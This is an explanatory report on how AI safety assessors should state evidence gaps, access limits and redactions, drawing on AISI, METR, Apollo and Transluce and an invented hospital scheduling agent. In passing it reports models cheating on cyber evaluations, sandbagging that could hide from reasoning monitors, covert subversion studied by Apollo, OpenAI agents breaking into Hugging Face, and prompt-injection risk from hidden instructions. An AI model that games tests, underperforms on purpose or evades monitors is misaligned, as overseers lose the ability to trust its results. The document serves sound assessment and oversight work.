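# Reporting confidence and evidence gaps in AI safety assessments

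## What a safety assessment rests on and what can be missing

In an AI safety assessment, a person or body that did not build an AI system judges whether it is safe enough for a given use. The assessor may be a government institute, a research non-profit, an auditing firm or one employee of a hospital that wants to buy the system. The company that built the system is called the developer, or the vendor when someone is buying from it. Assessors rarely see everything that matters. Most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the companies with the most capable ("frontier") systems. When developers give assessors more access, they usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence when the assessor works, what is examined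 and what is made public.

### From evidence to rating

The assessor gathers evidence, such as test scores and documents, and uses it to argue for a claim. *Third-Party Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025), published by an industry body of AI developers, gives the example "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". The assessor then uses one or more claims to reach a rating, which may be a score, a grade or a risk level. Someone uses that rating to decide whether to release, buy or insure the system.

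The argument can fail even when the evidence is sound. Many cybersecurity tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string. A high score may reflect real skill at attack or only skill at puzzles, and the Forum wants reviewers to find out which. It also wants them to look for unstated assumptions and the conditions under which a claim holds.

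An invented example will recur from here on. A hospital is considering an AI agent that books, moves and cancels outpatient appointments, and an assessor on its staff checks the agent against ten safety requirements, each counting the same. She finds five met: the agent opens only the records it needs, logs every change, passes urgent cases to a person, asks patients before cancelling, and stops when staff switch it off. One is unmet, because staff cannot restore the previous day's schedule after a bad batch of changes. Four remain unanswered:

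- whether the agent resists instructions that someone has hidden in a patient's message
- how quickly the vendor tells customers about incidents
- whether patients who write poor English wait longer for an appointment
- whether bookings stay correct when the system is very busy

The hospital's pass mark is 70%, or seven requirements out of ten, so the verdict hangs on those four.

Few of the people who read a result helped produce it. Brundage and colleagues have in mind users, insurers, investors, policymakers, company boards and regulators. Governments also follow results over time, which is one reason the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, considers repeat evaluations essential. Most of these readers see only the rating and perhaps a summary. The hospital's board will see "pass" or "fail", and unless the assessor takes care, it will not see the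 four open questions.

### Sources of evidence and kinds of access

Tests of the model are the most direct evidence. The developer's own documents come next. The system card describes a model's tests and safeguards at release, and in the risk report the developer argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. An assessor who uses either without checking it is relying on the developer's word. Internal records, such as incident logs and the minutes of safety decisions, can show whether the company did what it promised in those documents, and interviews with staff can show how a written rule works in practice. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have all of these because they think risk comes from software, hardware and management together. Testing the model alone would not reveal, for instance, that a company uses a dangerous system internally and never releases it.

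How much of this evidence an assessor gets depends on their access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to the model itself into black-box, grey-box and white-box.

An assessor with black-box access sends queries and reads the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. This is enough to find out, for example, whether a version of the model without refusals can write working attack code. The reasoning helps the assessor distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that declined to do it.

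Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each possible word. With these, an assessor can tell whether the model was nearly certain to give a right answer or gave it by chance, and so can measure performance more precisely with the same number of questions.

With white-box access, an assessor can examine every part of a model, including its internal activity as it runs, and can train it further ("fine-tuning"). The assessor can briefly fine-tune the model on a dangerous task to find out whether it already had a skill it appeared to lack.

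Outside-the-box access covers information about the system and the company, such as training data, internal test results and details of safeguards. Charnock and colleagues call nearly the same material "model information". With this access, an assessor can find out, for example, whether the developer ran its published tests on the model it is selling or on a specially tuned variant, which no amount of querying would reveal.

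The time available limits all four. AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator at the time, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest assessments that Charnock and colleagues consider exceed twenty working days. Short assessments and shallow access raise the chance of a false negative, in which the assessor misses a dangerous capability. Too little time can also produce a false positive, since an assessor who can't repeat a test may mistake a fluke for a capability.

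Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and an evaluator allowed to fine-tune a model learns things that would help an attacker if they leaked. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks as other industries do, with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and on-site document rooms, but they concede that some of the technical remedies are not yet efficient enough for wide use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, so for now each developer and assessor largely work it out between themselves.

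### The UK institute in September 2026

Access can grow, as with the embedded assessments at OpenAI, in which outsiders work inside the company, but it can also shrink. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements and has no legal power to make a company share one. The agreements seemed to be holding in June 2026, when a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been among a handful of organisations with early access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

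On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners, and AISI had not tested it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter to a parliamentary committee in which AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to the model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". De Zoete also confirmed in his letter that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

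AISI probably did not have access to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna before their launch on 22 September, but this is not established. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until a US review. It cited two unnamed sources, a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and OpenAI declined to comment, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. ITPro links the request to the three models, but neither company replied when ITPro asked for confirmation.

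The same request may also explain Mythos 5.1, but this is a further guess, since that model came out three weeks before the report. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the defence think tank RUSI, notes that a US executive order had already provided for a voluntary government preview ahead of any other "trusted partner", so the guess is reasonable.

Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the US administration had reinstated AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said publicly that AISI was evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name every model, and ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to any model beyond Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access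 to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but that is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the figure may reflect when the news was published more than how long AISI lacked access.

### Six kinds of evidence gap

An evidence gap is something that is relevant to a conclusion and that the assessor did not examine or could not learn from. Gaps come in six kinds.

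- Never requested: nobody looked for the evidence. AISI tested OpenAI models on a simulated company network and did not measure how much they could help a human attacker, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).
- Refused: the developer withholds the evidence, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.
- Answered vaguely: a reply arrives and settles nothing. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models. Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models under test, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows. That reply is compatible with yes and with no.
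- Seen but redacted: the assessor saw the evidence and the published report leaves it out. Brundage and colleagues expect this to be normal practice, with full reports for boards and some regulators and shortened ones for everybody else.
- Examined but uninformative: the assessor ran the test or read the document and learned little. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model reaches the goal by a trick, its score is poor evidence of the skill that the test was meant to measure.
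- Out of date: the evidence was good once. Developers change models and the software around them constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

All six occur at the hospital. The four unanswered requirements account for four of them. The other two are easier to miss because one is outside the list of ten and the other concerns a requirement that the assessor marked as met.

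| Kind of gap | At the hospital (invented) | What could close it |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested | Nobody asked whether the vendor trains its models on patients' messages | Asking |
| Refused | The vendor will not share its test results on hidden instructions | A confidentiality agreement, or the hospital's own test |
| Answered vaguely | The vendor reports incidents "in line with industry practice" | A question that needs a number of hours as its answer |
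| Seen but redacted | The assessor read a security report on access to records, and her summary omits it | Letting a second reader see the report |
| Examined but uninformative | Twenty trial bookings were too few to show whether poor English means a longer wait | A larger trial |
| Out of date | The load test covers last year's version of the agent | A new test, or proof that nothing relevant has changed |

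The gaps need different remedies and can reveal different things about the developer. A question that nobody asked reflects only on the assessor. A refusal may reflect on the developer, but Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the US, which suggests a reason other than fear of what AISI would find. The vague answer about incidents could come from a vendor with something to hide or from a salesperson who did not know. With the redacted security report, the assessor has good grounds for her finding, but the ward managers who read her summary have only her word for it. The small trial and the old load test count neither for nor against the vendor, and more cooperation from the vendor would not make twenty bookings more informative. If an assessor enters "not available" in all six rows, whoever sets the rating afterwards cannot tell these gaps apart.

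### Risk and confidence

A rating gives the level of risk, while confidence describes how well the evidence supports that rating. Two scheduling agents could both be rated "low risk" on very different evidence. The first agent's assessor might have spent five weeks with white-box access, read the incident log, interviewed the engineers, and tried several hundred times without success to make the agent leak a patient's record. The second agent's assessor might have spent three days sending it queries, read the system card, and found nothing wrong.

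Both agents have the same label, but a serious fault would be surprising only in the first. A hospital might reasonably install the first everywhere and try the second in one clinic while it gathers more evidence. Re-labeling the second agent "medium risk" because the evidence is thin would be a mistake, since a later reader could not tell whether "medium" meant a known moderate danger or an assessment based on only three days of work. Brundage and colleagues separate risk from strength of evidence by using a different scale, the AI Assurance Levels, to grade the depth of the checking.

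Confidence also depends on whether a finding is a success or a failure. One success proves that a model can do something, but even many failures don't prove that it can't, because a better attempt might have worked. In AISI's test on the simulated company network, published in December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the protected part of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes an AISI blog post that described the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". Help Net Security adds that better software around the models, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved their results.

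Other gaps in the same test, by contrast, made the task easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The floor therefore applies to a somewhat easier network than the one AISI meant to build. The test supports high confidence that these models can devise new attack techniques without help, but much less confidence that they would succeed against a real organisation with people monitoring its network. An official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

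## Stating what was examined, withheld and redacted

Readers can allow for the misconfigured router in AISI's network test only because the published accounts mention it. Usually only the assessor knows which documents never arrived and which tests ran short of time. These gaps belong in a scope statement, a short passage near the front of a report that sets out what the assessor examined, what was missing and who could influence the text.

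### The parts of a scope statement

A scope statement starts with the exact system and the dates, because the model behind a product name can change. In its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) names two versions of the model, the final one and a variant it calls "railfree". METR also explains that it sent queries through an API, a connection that lets one program query another, and could read the raw chain of thought, which is the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. From this, a reader can tell that METR had black-box access to the model.

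A report should state the purpose of the assessment alongside the version. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), explains that some evaluations represent a typical user and others a specialist or a malicious user. A model that refuses an ordinary user's request may still comply with a determined attacker's, so a good result from one kind of test can't be assumed to hold for the other.

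The assessor then lists what they requested and what they received. OpenAI also gave METR a setup guide for Codex, its coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire. A list of what the assessor received does not reveal gaps by itself, because a reader cannot tell whether the developer refused to share a missing document or the assessor never requested it. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the research lab Transluce promises that when it reports on OpenAI's internal tests, it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

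When a developer refuses to share material, the assessor should record the developer's reason. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo Research if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the material is unflattering. The reason matters because on-site reading or a confidentiality agreement may ease worries about security and trade secrets, but neither helps if the developer cannot extract the data. The assessor should also say whether they could check the reason, since "intellectual property" can cover almost anything inside an AI company.

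A report should also state how much time the investigators had and how that affected their work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they handed a large part of the analysis to AI agents, and they acknowledged in their report that such agents have much worse judgment than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. To weigh the findings, readers need to know that unreliable software did much of the analysis, because "six days on site" would mean little to most of them.

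Readers also need to know who could edit or block the text. METR says at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol report that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. A finding OpenAI objected to might therefore be missing, though the note does not show that OpenAI changed anything.

Developers have even more control when they publish the outsiders' findings themselves. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI said it reports such findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Someone who reads only the system card cannot tell which findings, if any, OpenAI left out on those grounds.

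The same disclosure should cover payment and staffing. Transluce states that it takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, that OpenAI covers the computing costs, and that OpenAI must approve the employees Transluce sends. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are ordinary grounds, but readers should still know that the company being assessed could reject assessors.

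The last part connects each gap to the conclusion it weakens. A general remark about "limited access" leaves readers to discount every finding equally, including those that rest on complete evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around verifying or falsifying the developer's specific safety claims. With this design, a missing document usually bears on an identifiable claim, so the assessor can name that claim.

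A scope statement can't list a question that nobody thought of. The hospital's assessor did not ask whether the vendor trains its models on patients' messages, so she cannot report the answer as missing. But she can list every question she did ask, and a colleague who looks after patient records might then notice that this one is missing.

### The hospital's gap table

Suppose the assessor examined version 3.1 of the scheduling agent over ten working days in March. The vendor gave her a test account, a manual, a security report and an interview with one engineer. The vendor could ask her to remove trade secrets but could not change her findings. She states all this in the opening paragraph. She also states there that she left out the security report's contents at the vendor's request, although her finding on access to records depends on them.

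The four unanswered requirements go into a table.

| Requirement | Requested | Arrived | Reason for the gap | Conclusion affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists instructions hidden in a patient's message | The vendor's test results | Nothing | The vendor refused, citing security, and the hospital ran no test of its own | Whether the agent can act on patients' messages without a person checking |
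| Tells customers quickly about incidents | The longest delay, in hours | "In line with industry practice" | The vendor gave no number when asked a second time | Whether the hospital would hear of a fault in time to stop the agent |
| Does not make patients who write poor English wait longer | A trial with realistic messages | Results from twenty bookings | The trial was too small to show a difference | Whether the agent treats these patients fairly |
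| Keeps bookings correct when the system is very busy | A load test of version 3.1 | A load test of version 2.4, from last year | The vendor has not repeated the test | Whether the agent can cope with the whole hospital's bookings |

The last column is the most useful for the hospital's board. The missing load test matters a great deal if the agent will serve every department on a Monday morning, but much less if it starts in one small clinic. The refused test results would matter less if the agent took bookings only through a form with fixed choices, because patients could not then send it messages containing hidden instructions. Neither arrangement would help with the incident notices, so the board might reasonably insist that the contract set a deadline for them in hours. If the board were told only "four requirements unanswered", it could still decide whether to buy the agent, but it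 would have little basis for buying it with limits or conditions.

The table also protects the assessor. If the agent later double-books a clinic during a busy week, she can show that she asked for a current load test and did not get one.

### "We found none", "we could not tell" and "we did not look"

An assessor should avoid writing that there is "no evidence" that the agent keeps patients with poor English waiting. The sentence would be true whether she had run a large trial and seen no difference, run a small trial that was unlikely to show one, or run no trial at all.

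"We found none" is a real result when the assessor's search would probably have exposed the problem. The report should therefore state how she searched and how much she checked. The hospital's assessor could write that she compared the access log with 3,000 test bookings and found no case where the agent opened a record it did not need. If she had compared only ten bookings, "we found none" would still be accurate, but she would very likely have missed a fault that occurs once in a hundred bookings.

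"We looked and could not tell" fits the trial of twenty bookings. Suppose ten patients writing in good English waited twelve days on average and ten writing in poor English waited fourteen. If individual waits typically differ from the average by about a week, the difference between two such averages will vary by about three days through chance alone. The two extra days could therefore be unequal treatment or luck, and the assessor would mislead the board by reporting either that the agent had passed or that it had discriminated.

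"We did not look" is the easiest of these sentences to leave out, because the assessor has nothing to describe. The hospital's assessor needs to say it about the hidden instructions, and AISI needs to say it about the help that models could give a human attacker. Unless an assessor states such an omission, someone will eventually cite the test as reassurance about something it did not cover.

These differences tend to disappear when somebody else shortens the report. An assessor can reduce this risk by writing the short version too. For the hospital's board, it might be: "Five requirements were met, one was not, and four are unanswered. We did not test whether hidden instructions can take over the agent."

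### Published reporting standards

Assessors can use an existing reporting standard called STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). It covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and it includes 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. It is meant to give outsiders enough information to judge the quality and rigour of a test. Developers can use it as a checklist for their own reports, and reviewers can use it to grade existing ones.

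*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM reporting standard. The reports came out before STREAM, so a missing item shows a weakness in reporting but not a refusal to follow an agreed rule.

*Audit Cards* (2025) argues that current audit reports are incomplete and inconsistent, and proposes a checklist for recording the context and practical constraints of any type of AI assessment. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate, and Transluce has chosen it as the basis for documenting the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

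The three therefore deal with limitations at different levels. STREAM is closest to the experiment, where a limitation might be a small set of questions. Audit Cards cover the circumstances of the assessment, and AEF-1 covers the terms on which the assessor works. A developer could describe a biological benchmark in full detail without telling the reader whether outsiders could inspect the model's training or publish a critical finding. The hospital's assessor doesn't need the chemical and biological criteria, but she does need all three levels: twenty bookings is a limitation of the trial, ten working days is a circumstance of the assessment, and the vendor's right to remove trade secrets is a term of her work.

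### Redactions in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*

For a report METR published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report from the information it was allowed to use.

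METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens with a "redaction summary statement", in which METR says that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what the text explicitly notes. Such a statement is useful because the assessor has seen the redacted material and can tell readers whether it would have changed the argument.

METR would have "qualified" the statement, that is, attached an exception, only if it considered the redacted material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It calls this a subjective judgment. Companies could remove or anonymise any other non-public information about themselves without a note, and METR acknowledges that this removed a number of interesting details that supported its key claims. Companies may therefore have redacted a fair amount even when the statement is unqualified.

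METR could vouch only for material it had seen, so its statement does not cover documents that a company never handed over. METR also judged the importance of the removed details in relation to its own conclusions about the risk that AI agents might operate inside companies without permission. An insurer who wanted to know which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring might have found some of those details very important.

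The companies could not block the report, because METR's agreements gave them no right to approve it. METR sent them a draft for notice a week before the planned publication, then made small edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. METR describes these terms as a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but OpenAI still had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol post in June. Readers therefore could not assume that the terms of one METR report applied to another published within weeks of it, which is a good argument for putting a scope statement in every report.

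As a further protection, any participant could leave the pilot silently and for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot tell from the public list of four participants whether another company started and dropped out.

METR also acknowledges that its dependence on the companies' goodwill for access influenced both its decision to offer a silent exit and smaller judgments. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

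Each of these choices is defensible on its own. An assessor should not publish weak accusations, and a report on a whole industry does not have to rank companies. But the omissions all favour the companies. Several weak signs that point the same way can together be meaningful evidence, and readers cannot weigh signs they never see. METR stands by its claims and conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that it suppressed a major finding. It is reasonable for readers to trust the main conclusions more than the tone, and not to treat the absence of criticism of a particular company as evidence that it did well.

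METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and it wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. A redaction statement helps only with disclosure to the public. For disclosure to the assessor, the assessor needs a record of what it requested and what the company refused.

### The embedded assessments at OpenAI

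In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they would receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needed. Most of the work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

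| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
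| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo Research negotiated the most detailed terms on what it may disclose about the limits of its work. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to publicly explain the work's conditions and limitations as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms in his newsletter, thezvi.

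Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training encourages models to do and one on evaluations, internal use and the detection of bad behaviour. Each report will cover Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions Apollo could not assess. This commits Apollo in advance to stating what it did not examine, which assessors otherwise tend to forget to do.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how far they prevent readers from judging those conclusions. METR's redaction statement dealt mainly with the effect on its conclusions. The effect on readers also matters, because the public may be unable to check even a sound conclusion.

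Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless it can confirm the information independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement to which the company can be held. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for the outage in the logs and report it on that evidence. If it had no access to the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the outage. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The public would then know roughly where the gap was, but probably not what the engineer had said.

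The scope of the assessments will also limit what a clean result shows. METR will examine only the largest training run, so finding no serious misbehaviour there will not rule it out in the others. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR proposed. One of the claims Apollo will test is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and its evidence includes behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. If the monitors miss most attempts, finding none among the flagged cases will mean little. Apollo will also test whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, and that result will determine how much confidence the first one deserves.

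Transluce has editorial control over its report and will have access to at least one internal-only model, but it may publish results only on released models. The newest models are often the ones outsiders most want to know about, so the public report may leave out some of the most interesting evidence. The complete version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the same committee. The dispute procedure ends there, and Transluce describes no outside arbiter.

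### Criticism of OpenAI's terms and the company's reply

Critics found the November terms much narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She thinks talking to employees is important because it shows outsiders what they have missed.

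Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee with a safety concern would therefore have to accept that the company would know about the conversation. Mowshowitz thinks staff have further reason to be wary because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration. All three see the new terms as a retreat from Altman's commitment. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman made his promise.

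Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate, and that it set different terms for each of them. Goodfire's "deep access" has no public definition. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and approves of the choice of assessors, but he points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A reader would not discover this gap in the overall programme from any one assessor's scope statement, even an honest one.

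OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for obtaining company statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for the safety claims under assessment.

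The critics are right about the promise. Transluce, which has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI's point about missing standards may explain why the terms differ between assessors, but it does not answer the complaint, since Altman named the level of access himself. Ahmad's defence is stronger, because an assessor testing one claim about one training run may learn more from that run's records than from months of Slack messages. But narrow access works only when the assessor already knows what to ask for, and Von Arx argues that outsiders often don't.

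The terms for describing limits look better than the terms for access. In June OpenAI had to approve METR's text before publication. Under the November agreements, Apollo can report the questions it could not assess and the attestations OpenAI declined, and Transluce can report the requests OpenAI turned down. Only their reports will show whether they make full use of these rights. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI were due to begin in early December. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow them in early 2027 with a longer assessment and broader access, but have not settled the details.

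## Relying on developer statements that have not been verified

Apollo's terms let it ask OpenAI for attestations because outsiders cannot find out some facts about an AI system on their own. For example, usually only the developer knows which behaviour it rewarded during training. An assessor who leaves out every such fact may reach no useful conclusion, but one who assumes the convenient answer without saying so misleads the reader. The assessor can instead draw a conditional conclusion by naming an assumption the conclusion needs, asking the developer to confirm it, and writing that the conclusion holds only if the developer's answer is true.

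Suppose version 2.4 of the agent passed the hospital's outdated load test, and the vendor's engineer says in his interview that nothing affecting bookings has changed since then. The assessor could write, "If nothing affecting bookings has changed, last year's load test still applies. The vendor told us that nothing has, and we did not check." She still lists the requirement among the four unanswered ones, because a remark in an interview is not enough to count it as met, but the board now knows that the answer depends on whether anything affecting bookings has changed.

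### METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025 METR assessed whether OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or any model OpenAI might develop in the following six months, could speed up AI research more than tenfold or keep itself running without human control ("rogue replication"). METR concluded that both were unlikely.

The argument starts from the model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR measured it at about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. This was in line with the trend for earlier models. METR then extended the trend on pessimistic assumptions, which gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It expected most reasonable projections of this kind to stay below 20 hours, and judged that a model at that level would still be too unreliable to pose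 either danger.

METR could measure the time horizon itself, but it had no direct way to find out whether the measurement was misleading. It therefore listed five assumptions and set OpenAI's statements beside them. In slightly shortened form, they were:

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI stated |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information or otherwise mislead the evaluation | OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant capabilities, and there was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning |
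| There was no reason to expect a large jump in the model's ability to underperform on purpose or tamper with tests | The capabilities METR measured fit the increase in training compute, and there is no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning is harder to monitor than METR would assume |
| METR's results agree with what OpenAI's researchers know | No known evidence directly contradicts the core results, and OpenAI has shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically |
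| The model has no unexpectedly easy opportunity to sabotage evidence gathering, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI does not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and some human oversight covers any security-critical use |
| The assumptions behind the 20-hour limit are reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them |

Under the table METR writes: "We have not independently verified these statements, and assume they are true".

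Some of OpenAI's answers are narrower than the assumptions beside them. METR needed to assume that training gave the model no incentive to hide information, but OpenAI ruled out only "direct" pressure. The answer about monitoring concerns GPT-5, an earlier model. The entry on the 20-hour limit contains no claim that readers can examine. METR had allowed for the possibility that OpenAI was using a similarly capable model internally 60 days before the release. It chose that number before OpenAI told it anything, and later received confidential information that, in its view, justified the limit.

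### What would fail if a statement were false

If OpenAI was wrong about training pressure, METR would lose much of its evidence against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. METR looked for signs of this in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning. An AI monitor checked 51 of them and flagged seven, which METR's staff reviewed and found to be false alarms. The staff read the other 30 themselves and found no signs of sandbagging. The monitor had caught 79% of an earlier set of artificial examples.

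But the monitor and the staff could only find thoughts the model had written down. If training had taught it not to write down signs of sandbagging, its transcripts could look as clean as those of a model that wasn't sandbagging. The measured time horizon might then be far below the model's real ability. METR would still have other benchmark scores and general evidence that models of that generation were bad at hiding complicated reasoning, though it already described its evidence on this point as weak.

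A false statement about tools would instead undermine the forecast. METR tried the model with OpenAI's Codex software and with a simpler setup, and both seemed to do worse than METR's own, but it could not test internal tools it didn't know about. If OpenAI had one that doubled the model's time horizon, the forecast would also roughly double, to nearly 27 hours, because METR multiplies the starting value by a growth factor. An improvement of about 50% would be enough to reach 20 hours. METR never claimed that models become dangerous at 20 hours, so its conclusion might still be true, but the report would no longer contain an argument for it.

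METR had little time to check any of this. It sent its questions on 5 November, received answers to the most critical ones on 10 November, and shared a draft with OpenAI on 14 November. In between, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version under test, so METR had to collect its main results again. OpenAI, which supplied the assumptions METR relied on, also had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not lead it to change any conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the report as robust oversight.

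### The assurance checklist and the reviews of Anthropic

METR introduced these questions, which it calls an "assurance checklist", in its August 2025 assessment of GPT-5. METR says in its *Progress Report* (2025) that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that its measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. Lucas Sato, one of METR's authors, said on the forum LessWrong that METR had redacted the checklist's exact wording from the public report and that this did not affect the conclusions.

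That October, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) published the full list of questions. Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions, and METR agreed. The checklist contained ten assumptions. Some were precise, such as that METR could read the model's raw reasoning rather than a summary, and others were broad, such as that Anthropic was withholding nothing that researchers would consider essential. METR could not publish the answers or say which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, published a month later, did summarize both the questions and the answers.

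Besides the answers to the checklist, METR used three forms of non-public evidence from Anthropic: existing documents, further written answers and interviews.

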